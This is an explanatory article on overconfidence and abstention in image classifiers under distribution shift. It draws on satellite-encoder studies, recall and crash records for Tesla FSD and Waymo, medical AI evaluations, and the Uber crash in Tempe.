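Lehmann and colleagues tested both methods on satellite and aerial pictures. They used 16 encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into an embedding. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial pictures, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers froze the encoders' weights and trained only a small classifier on top of each, always in the same way. Four datasets required one label per picture, such as the type of land, and five required a label for every pixel, such as whether it belongs to a building.

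They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test pictures, at five severities. The lightest cloud covered about a fifth of the pixels and the heaviest covered the whole picture. The table gives averages over the four datasets with one label per picture. Calibration error means the expected calibration error (ECE):

| Test pictures | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | Calibration error, encoders trained on satellite or aerial pictures | Calibration error, encoders trained on photographs |
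|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Almost every classifier became overconfident. Even the lightest cloud raised the calibration error to 0.12 for the first group and 0.09 for the second.

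People probably can't read some of these pictures either. An accuracy of 8 percent is close to the 7 percent that guessing would get on these datasets. A classifier could still be well calibrated on such pictures by giving every class a low score, but these classifiers gave high scores.

Good calibration on clean pictures hardly predicted good calibration under cloud. At cloud severity 3, the reported rank correlation was 0.07, which means that about 64 of the 120 possible pairs of encoders kept their order, compared with about 60 expected by chance. The correlation for accuracy was 0.39, or about 83 pairs. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but the correlations also fell as noise and blur became more severe.

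The datasets with a label for every pixel gave similar results. Lehmann and colleagues tested them only with noise and blur, because in one of these datasets the task is to find real clouds. The strongest blur multiplied the calibration error by an average of 4.75 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial pictures and 3.47 for the others. The strongest noise multiplied it by 8.30 and 7.34, respectively.

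Surprisingly, training on satellite pictures made overconfidence on satellite pictures worse. Lehmann and colleagues found that corrupting a picture changed its embedding less in encoders trained on satellite pictures than in encoders trained on photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between clean and corrupted embeddings was about 0.82 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. If the embedding barely changes, the classifier that uses it receives nearly the same numbers and gives nearly the same confidence, even when the picture has lost details the classifier needs.

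The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. One encoder, Panopticon, had stable embeddings yet produced the fewest confident errors of this kind. The two groups also differ in size and design, and training for the photograph encoders often included blurred and recoloured pictures.

### The repairs

Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean pictures, since developers usually have no labelled pictures of future conditions. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling raised the average calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph group.

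Some encoders changed more than the averages suggest. The Swin-Tiny encoder had the worst calibration of all 16 on clean pictures and the best at cloud severity 3. Temperature scaling raised its calibration error under that cloud from 0.09 to about 0.16, probably because its confidence scores had been too low on clean pictures, so the correction raised them everywhere. Some of the apparently good calibration under cloud may just have been low confidence in general.

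The five-classifier ensembles had mixed results. Under the heaviest cloud, an ensemble lowered the calibration error of one encoder, OLMo-Base, from 0.62 to 0.44, but raised that of another, Prithvi, by 0.027. This is a weak test of the method because all five classifiers used the same frozen encoder, so they all lose any detail that cloud removes from the embedding. An ordinary deep ensemble trains whole networks separately, so their predictions can differ more.

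The third repair replaced the classifier on top with a Gaussian-process probe, which averages over a range of functions that fit the training data instead of using one set of weights. The probe roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108. A classifier that was less confident about everything would produce a similar pattern. If we weight the errors by how often each condition occurs, the probe has a lower average calibration error only when the heaviest cloud affects more than about a fifth of the pictures. It also needed careful tuning, and Lehmann and colleagues present it as exploratory.

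### Accuracy and coverage

Abstention can work with poorly calibrated scores, as long as right answers score higher than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with an accuracy–coverage curve. They accept answers in order from most to least confident and record the accuracy of the accepted answers at each level of coverage, which is the share of answers accepted.

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers with scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.52. The fourth, eighth and tenth are wrong. An ideal ordering would put all seven right answers first:

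| Coverage | Lowest score accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy with ideal ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.96 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 100% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 100% |
| 70% | 0.77 | 6 of 7 (86%) | 100% |
| 90% | 0.60 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 78% |
| 100% | 0.52 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 70% |

The wrong answer with a score of 0.95 does the most damage because the system can avoid it only by giving up most of its coverage. Lowering all the scores without changing their order would change only the second column of the table.

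Confidence scores work well for this purpose on familiar pictures. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 ordinary pictures. It got 708 wrong. Handing over the 1,000 least confident answers to a person removed 425 of those errors, or 60 percent, and lowered the error rate from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent among the remaining answers. A random selection of 1,000 would have contained about 71 errors. Among the 5,000 most confident answers, only eight were wrong.

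This network was overconfident too. On a separate set of 1,000 pictures, its average confidence was 98.1 percent and its accuracy was 92.4 percent. The scores were not accurate probabilities, but they were still useful for deciding which answers to check first.

### Abstention under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy rises when a system drops its least confident 10 percent of answers. As the corruptions grew more severe, the average gain fell towards zero. It became slightly negative for the random-filter baseline under cloud, and for OLMo-Base, TerraMind and DOFA-Base under sensor noise. In these cases, the answers the system dropped were right slightly more often than those it kept.

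Part of this decline is unavoidable. If accuracy is 84 percent, dropping 10 percent of the answers, all of them wrong, raises it to 84/90, or 93 percent, a gain of 9 points. If accuracy is 15 percent, the same step gains less than 2 points, because most of the remaining answers are still wrong. A gain near zero under the heaviest cloud therefore doesn't prove that the scores have become worthless.

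A second measure in the study covers the whole curve. It is the average gap between the real and ideal accuracy over all levels of coverage. The gap is zero for an ideal ordering. If a classifier has accuracy a, a random ordering gives

average gap = −a × ln(a)

Applying this formula to the average accuracies gives a rough scale for the reported gaps:

| Test pictures | Measured gap | Gap if the order were random | Ratio |
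|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.26 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 0.71 |

On this estimate, the scores were still somewhat informative under the heaviest cloud, though much less than on clean pictures. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention can't avoid the confident errors. This holds for a system that always drops a tenth of its answers, or one whose threshold was set on clean pictures. To avoid those errors under heavy cloud, a system would have to decline nearly everything, and its scores are too high to trigger that.

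The researchers also counted wrong answers with confidence above 0.9 whose embeddings the corruption had moved more than usual. These made up 14 percent of all answers for encoders trained on satellite or aerial pictures and 6 percent for those trained on photographs. An operator would most want to catch these errors, but they are among the first answers a confidence threshold accepts.

### What separates real from ideal abstention

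Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap to five causes. Some pictures are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong. The classifier may be too simple for the task, or its scores may rank answers in the wrong order. Small test sets add random error. The fifth cause combines incomplete training and distribution shift.

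They prove that the first four causes together put an upper limit on the gap, and add the fifth for practical use. The formula doesn't divide the gap exactly among the causes, because one change can affect several of them. As printed, its term for an overly simple classifier can be large even for a perfect classifier, since it compares the chance that the answer is right with the chance that the label is class 1. The experiments are better evidence for the separate causes than the formula is.

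In those experiments, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, and pictures that human labellers disagreed on lowered the networks' curve. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap between the two curves. Ensembles of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging changes how the answers are ranked.

Temperature scaling can also change the order, but only in unusual cases. Suppose one picture has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their confidence scores are 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second picture now ranks higher. This happens because a higher temperature raises weak alternatives more than strong ones, and the first picture has two weak alternatives to its top class while the second has a strong one. The order never changes when there are only two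 classes.

Rabanser and Papernot then tested abstention on shifted inputs. They pooled all 15 standard corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures at each severity. They also used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides for cancer detection, and tested the classifier on slides from a different hospital. The real curve fell further below the ideal one as the corruptions became stronger, and the change of hospital also contributed to the gap.

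These results agree with the satellite study, and the slides show that the problem isn't limited to artificial corruptions. But the gap can widen simply because there are more errors to misrank. In the satellite study, for example, the gap for a random ordering more than doubled between clean pictures and cloud severity 3.

### Distance from familiar examples

If confidence fails under shift, the values inside the network might help identify unusual inputs. Gogulapati tested a simple version of this idea by averaging the internal values for correctly classified examples of each class, then measuring how far each new picture's values were from the average for its predicted class. Misclassified pictures were farther away on average (0.714) than correctly classified ones (0.558).

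However, distance was much worse than confidence for ranking answers. The 5,000 most trusted answers contained 48 errors when ranked by distance and 8 when ranked by confidence. Ranking by a combination of distance and two confidence measures left 34 errors. Adding distance made the combination worse, perhaps because it reordered answers that confidence had already ranked well.

Gogulapati also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5 percent, with a 95 percent guarantee. The table shows how many test pictures each method could then answer:

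| Labelled pictures for setting the threshold | Confidence | Distance | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 71% | none | none |
| 500 | 80% | none | 68% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 62% | 81% |

"None" means that no threshold passed, so the system would have to hand over every picture. Because the guarantee covers 315 possible rules at once, a rule passes only if it accepts at least 171 labelled pictures without an error, or more if it makes any. With only 250 pictures, a method that accepts even a few wrong answers will fail. Distance also needed 1,000 further labelled pictures to compute the class averages.

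This is one person's test of one network, trained once, on one easy dataset. Rabanser and Papernot give a reason to expect different results on harder tasks. They trained a small second network to predict, from the classifier's internal values, whether its answer was wrong. This was only a little better than using the classifier's own confidence on CIFAR-10, but substantially better on CIFAR-100 and on a set of images of 196 car types. The internal values can therefore contain useful information that the confidence score omits, even if a simple distance doesn't extract it.

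Gogulapati acknowledges that he didn't test *ShiftGuard* on corrupted or unfamiliar pictures, despite its name. The satellite study gives some reason to doubt that distance works under shift, because the more overconfident group of encoders had embeddings that changed less under corruption. The study also measured change by comparing each corrupted picture with its clean original, which a satellite operator wouldn't have.

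Lehmann and colleagues point to TARDIS, which uses a network's internal values to detect when conditions have changed. Its developers tested it on 17 kinds of shift in satellite pictures but didn't study whether confidence remained calibrated under those shifts. A warning is still useful, because the operator can then stop relying on a threshold set in clear weather.

Rabanser and Papernot suggest comparing the internal values for a batch of recent inputs with those for earlier ones. This can reveal a new camera or a change of season, but not which individual answers are wrong, and a single odd object would hardly affect the batch.

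### Labels from the new setting

A small set of labelled pictures from the new conditions gives more direct evidence. At cloud severity 3 in the satellite study, about a third of the answers were right, while the average confidence was roughly two-thirds. Fifty labelled pictures would be enough to reveal such a gap, but not to identify which answers were unreliable.

Zhou and colleagues use such labels to train the audit model in audited conformal prediction. This model can use the picture, the classifier's confidence and internal values, or the picture's distance from the classifier's training data, so developers don't have to choose one signal in advance. Suppose the classifier classifies a picture as "tumour" and the audit model estimates a 60 percent chance that this is right. One version of the method then assigns 0.6 to "tumour" and 0.4 to "no tumour". If the method produces a set containing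 both classes, a doctor has to decide.

The test used Camelyon17 slides, 90 percent from the hospital where the classifier had been trained and 10 percent from another. Ordinary conformal prediction met its target of including the right answer 90 percent of the time overall, but missed it on the slides where the classifier was least reliable. Temperature scaling had the same problem. Audited prediction sets contained the right answer more often on those slides and were about as small on average. To use the audit, the classifier's developers would need between 200 and 2,000 new labelled slides, some to train the audit model and the rest to set the thresholds.

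Retraining the classifier on the new labels gave larger sets that were similar in size for easy and hard slides. An audit model has a simpler task, since it only predicts whether an existing answer is right. In tests on artificial data, retraining began to separate reliable from unreliable cases only when many more labels were available. Zhou and colleagues also describe a procedure that compares auditing with retraining on part of the labelled data and keeps whichever works better for the unreliable cases.

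The labelled sample has to represent future cases. A sample of 200 slides with this mix would contain only about 20 from the second hospital, and these would be split between training the audit model and setting the thresholds. Slides from a third hospital would need new labels. A hospital can collect these labels before it relies on the software, but a car may drive into a kind of fog that its developers never encountered and so have no labelled pictures of.

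## Records from vehicles and medical software in service

Tesla's customers use its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in fog, dust and low sun. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. It uses only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver, a form of abstention with the driver as the fallback.

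### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, began examining this warning software in October 2024, after four crash reports. By March 2026 it had listed nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

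The poor view therefore seems to have disabled both vehicle recognition and the warning that should have alerted the driver when recognition failed. A warning just before impact leaves the driver no time to act.

Tesla reported a fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an update to the warning software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

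NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation covering an estimated 3.2 million cars. It said its concerns applied to both the original and the updated warning software, and it added six recent incidents for study. Tesla described gaps in its data and labels that had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

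In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to notice such conditions, and which ones it can't recognise. It also asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and how often the old and new versions of the warning software were right, raised false alarms or missed a real problem.

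Another request concerns changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether they caused more missed detections. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 percent of clear minutes. Someone who drives an hour a day would get about four false alerts a week, and might soon ignore all alerts. Tesla could eliminate most of the false alerts by raising the threshold, but this would also eliminate some real ones.

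In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. A driver who has looked away from the screen can miss a silent alert. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was not working properly, or that they had to take over.

Drivers' expectations may have mattered too. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla said FSD can react safely to any strange situation, however rare, because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. A large fleet encounters a greater number of rare situations, but its developers still have to notice them and train the software on them. These crashes also happened in glare, fog or airborne dust,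 which NHTSA calls relatively common.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash and the changes meant to reduce false detections. An October 2026 Digital Trends article, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, describes the probe as still under way. NHTSA has stated a concern and gathered evidence for it, but has not concluded that the cars are defective.

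### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's taxis have no driver to warn, so the software must handle every hazard itself or stop safely. The company has recalled its software several times. Such a recall is usually a software update, and the cars stay in service.

| Recall filed | Cars | Behaviour that led to the recall |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Set off again while a school bus still showed its stop signals |
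| May 2026 | 3,791 | Might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them |

The numbers count cars that had the software, and not cars that misbehaved.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars.

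These cars had apparently detected a reason to stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that they had stopped or were stopping for the bus, but set off again before it had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo also mentioned features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. A rule about clearing the way may have overridden the rule about waiting, but that is a guess.

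*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a news report, says the fault affected all software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release. If that is right, an update introduced the fault, and the millions of miles that Waymo's cars had driven before August were not evidence that the updated software was free of it.

The repair may not have been complete either. All the cars had new software by 17 November, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials knew of at least three incidents after that. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining an incident from 12 January 2026 along with the earlier ones in Austin. Another inquiry into incidents after the fix began in November 2026.

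The flood recall is the clearest case of software that detected a hazard but responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it slowed but drove in, and the flood swept it away. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, the recalled cars may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they may be unable to cross.

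The word "may" matters because a camera or laser can find the surface of the water without measuring its depth. The expected-cost rule still applies when the depth is uncertain. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the water is too deep, and driving into deep water does 1,000 units of harm. Stopping does 5 units, mostly through the risk that another car hits the vehicle from behind. Driving on then has an expected harm of 50, ten times that of stopping. Slowing down before driving in does little to reduce the harm if the water is deep enough to carry the car away.

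The construction-zone recall is harder to interpret. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms the number of cars, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the risk as driving at speed in such a zone. But Waymo left the form's cause field blank, as it did for the flood recall. The cars may have failed to detect the cones and signs, or detected them and planned a bad path. In Ghosh and colleagues' simulations, planners that were given the true position of every object still often failed in work zones, so the cars could have planned a bad path even with good recognition.

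NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers an earlier recall, involving Waymo cars that hit chains, gates and similar barriers without injuring anyone. This report doesn't give a cause either, but the collisions look more like recognition failures, since a chain across a driveway is thin and easy to miss.

Engineers need to know whether the car failed to detect the school bus or detected it but had the wrong rule for when to drive on. Training the software on more pictures of school buses won't help much in the second case.

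### Safer on average, with the same mistake in every car

Waymo's overall crash record is good. When the company announced the school-bus recall, its safety chief told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes of Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. They left out freeways and adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 percent fewer with other vehicles at junctions. Crashes with serious injuries were 85 percent less frequent, but there were so few that the true reduction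 could lie anywhere from 39 to 99 percent.

Waymo's own staff did most of this work, although they used crash reports that the company has to file with NHTSA. Kusano and colleagues also corrected the human figures because police never hear about some injury crashes. They assumed that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by nearly half. The result would hold without this correction. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes a company figure of 80 percent fewer injury crashes overall. If that figure includes the same correction, the reduction would still be 71 percent without it.

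Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), who included staff of the insurer Swiss Re, counted nine liability claims for property damage and two for injuries over 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance.

Deaths are too rare for either study to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer of them. Kusano and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover Waymo's problems in freeway construction zones, because it ends before they occurred and excludes freeways.

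A fleet can have a low average crash rate even if one fault keeps recurring. Suppose human drivers would have 300 injury crashes over some distance and a driverless fleet has 60, which is 80 percent fewer. One software fault causes five of the 60. If that fault became ten times as frequent, the fleet would have 105 injury crashes, still 65 percent fewer than human drivers. Most of Austin's illegal passes would not be counted in such a figure, because passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash.

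Mistakes also vary more among human drivers than among cars running the same software. One driver may misjudge floodwater and another may be careless around school buses, but a single update can give every car in a fleet the same fault overnight. An update that fixes a fault can reach the whole fleet just as quickly.

So I wouldn't treat the recalls as a refutation of the crash statistics, or the statistics as an answer to the recalls.

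 A regulator needs both, because they measure different things.

### Limits on where and when a system runs

An operating restriction can reduce harm before anyone repairs the software. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had this interim remedy by 20 April 2026, the day of the incident, while the full remedy was still in development. Regulators can also impose limits, as California did on Waymo on 11 November 2026.

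In Austin, the school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children. If those hours total four per school day, Waymo would lose 20 of the 168 hours in a week, or about 12 percent of its operating time. Its cars would then meet hardly any stopped school buses, whatever was wrong with the software, which is a clearer effect than most repairs to a neural network have.

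This case is unusually easy because the bus timetable is known in advance. Rain is harder, because a forecast for a whole city doesn't show which underpass will flood. A road crew can set up a construction zone overnight, before any map includes it. When hazards are less predictable, a restriction depends more on the car detecting that it has left the permitted conditions.

Waymo also owns its cars and can call them all in when a storm approaches, whereas Tesla's customers own theirs and decide when to set off and whether to switch FSD on. Tesla could still block FSD in areas with a fog warning. For a patch of fog or a sudden glare, though, it would have to rely on the software that detects degraded vision, and that software failed to give timely warnings in the nine crashes.

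### What another sensor would add

Radar waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and glare doesn't affect them. Radar might therefore have detected some of the vehicles that FSD missed. One document that Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the emails, tests and reports behind it. NHTSA hasn't published the document's contents.

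The value of a second sensor depends on how often both sensors fail at once. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a million. If the radar also misses a tenth of the vehicles that the camera misses, both miss one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than with independent misses but still ten times better than the camera alone. The misses should be fairly independent in fog, but not for a rare object that was missing from both systems' training data.

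The software must also handle conflicting sensor readings. Metal signs and bridges can return strong radar echoes, and braking for each one would be dangerous too.

A Waymo car equipped with cameras, radar and lidar drove into a flood after detecting the water. More sensors can't correct a bad decision about something the car has already detected. They seem promising for preventing crashes like Tesla's, where the software lost track of the vehicle ahead, but unlikely to help much in the school bus cases.

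### Medical software in hospitals and clinics

Many hospitals in the United States used a program from Epic, a maker of patient-record software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. A patient with sepsis got a higher score than one without it 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 83 percent in Epic's own figures. The program raised alerts for 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 cases. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found that the program's measured accuracy could depend on when they tested it. It ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time over the whole stay, but only 53 percent of the time before a doctor had ordered a blood culture,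 so it may have been picking up the doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

In Thailand, Google's program for detecting eye damage from diabetes rejected 21 percent of the first 1,838 pictures as too poor to judge, according to Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Many clinics couldn't darken the room enough to take clear pictures. Rejecting bad pictures is reasonable, but some patients then had to make unnecessary trips to a specialist. In a later study of 7,651 patients by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), the program found 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who read the same pictures found 85 percent, with about as many false alarms.

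Newer evidence from breast screening is stronger, because researchers assigned women at random. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software scored each X-ray and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. This cut the number of readings by 44 percent compared with ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the ordinary screening group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. A radiologist still looked at every X-ray, so the trial doesn't show that the software could work alone.

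### Missing denominators and selective reports

Records from cars rarely show how much the software was used or what it missed, whereas the Swedish researchers knew how many women they had screened and could wait for the missed cancers to appear. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the nine known crashes, because that requires the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. If FSD had been used for a billion miles in total, with 1 percent of them in fog, dust or glare, there would be one known crash per 1.1 million miles in those conditions. If the share were 0.1 percent, there would be one per 111,000. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply the total but not the share in poor visibility.

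Even a correct crash rate would describe FSD and its drivers together. When FSD misses a vehicle and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to count. The software may therefore fail far more often than the crash list shows, and it would have more crashes without an attentive driver.

The rate behind Austin's 19 illegal passes is also unknown, because it depends on how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met there. If they met 1,000, they illegally passed about 2 percent of them, and if they met 20,000, about 0.1 percent. A comparison with human drivers would require knowing how many stopped school buses those drivers met and how many they passed illegally.

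Much of what companies do report stays secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response in the visibility investigation, so the public file contains no version of it. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla sought similar protection for data on eight incidents. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* reports that Tesla confirmed either FSD or Autopilot, its simpler assistance system, was active in a September 2026 crash. Tesla withheld the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road met the system's operating conditions. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the software failed or whether an operating restriction would have helped.

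Journalists have tried to fill some of the gaps. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, use federal filings to describe three further deaths, and Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, follows such cases over time. Their lists are biased because they start from deaths and leave out uneventful trips. Also, a system that was active during a crash may not have caused it.

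Company statistics tend to err in the other direction, because a company chooses which comparisons to publish and when. Some failures are recorded only because someone happened to be looking. Austin's 19 incidents are known because its school district documented them, and a district that kept no count would have had none to report, no matter how the robotaxis there behaved.

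## Reports on single accidents and false alarms

Fleet records rarely show what a car's software computed in the seconds before a crash. Investigators of a single accident can sometimes recover this from the car's logs and find the step where a wrong output led to the crash.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An Uber employee, the operator, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

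| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drives on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | Drives on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | Drives on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Drives on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and following the left lane | Drives on |
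| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | Drives on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Drives on |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gently |

The software detected the woman from about 350 feet away and tracked her until the impact, but it mislabelled her and predicted her path incorrectly. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and predicted that it would stay where it was.

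Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. For more than four seconds, the woman walked towards the car's lane while the software predicted that she would stand still or move along the lane to the left.

Even if Uber's software had labeled the woman a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from their movement, and only if the label stayed the same. The NTSB isn't consistent about why the software never labeled her a pedestrian. One passage blames the lack of a crosswalk, while another describes recognition and the missing goal as separate limitations.

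The software's guesses determined what the car did from the start, because each predicted path kept it at about 44 mph. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to pass the "other" object on the right, the direction she was walking.

The NTSB's timeline lists no confidence scores, but the changing labels were a sign that the software couldn't reliably identify what was ahead. If the car had started braking gently 4.2 seconds before impact, at 2 metres per second squared, it would have reached the same point about 1.5 seconds later than it did, at 19 mph. At an ordinary walking pace, the pedestrian would have been about two metres further on by then and probably out of its way.

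That doesn't prove that a car should slow down whenever a label changes. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the log of one crash doesn't record how often labels changed on the other trips when nothing was in the way.

### The second without braking

When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

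The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after one second, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would have reduced the speed of the collision but not prevented it. According to the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking Uber permitted, which was longer than the time left. It would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, compared with the actual 39. If the car had instantly braked as hard as the road allowed, it could have stopped in about 21 metres.

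The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's software switched off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to set which command the brakes would follow if the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

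### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time in motion looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react in time to avoid the crash.

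The dashboard video makes this seem doubtful, because the woman appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. But investigators who visited the road at night found that people could see much further than the video shows.

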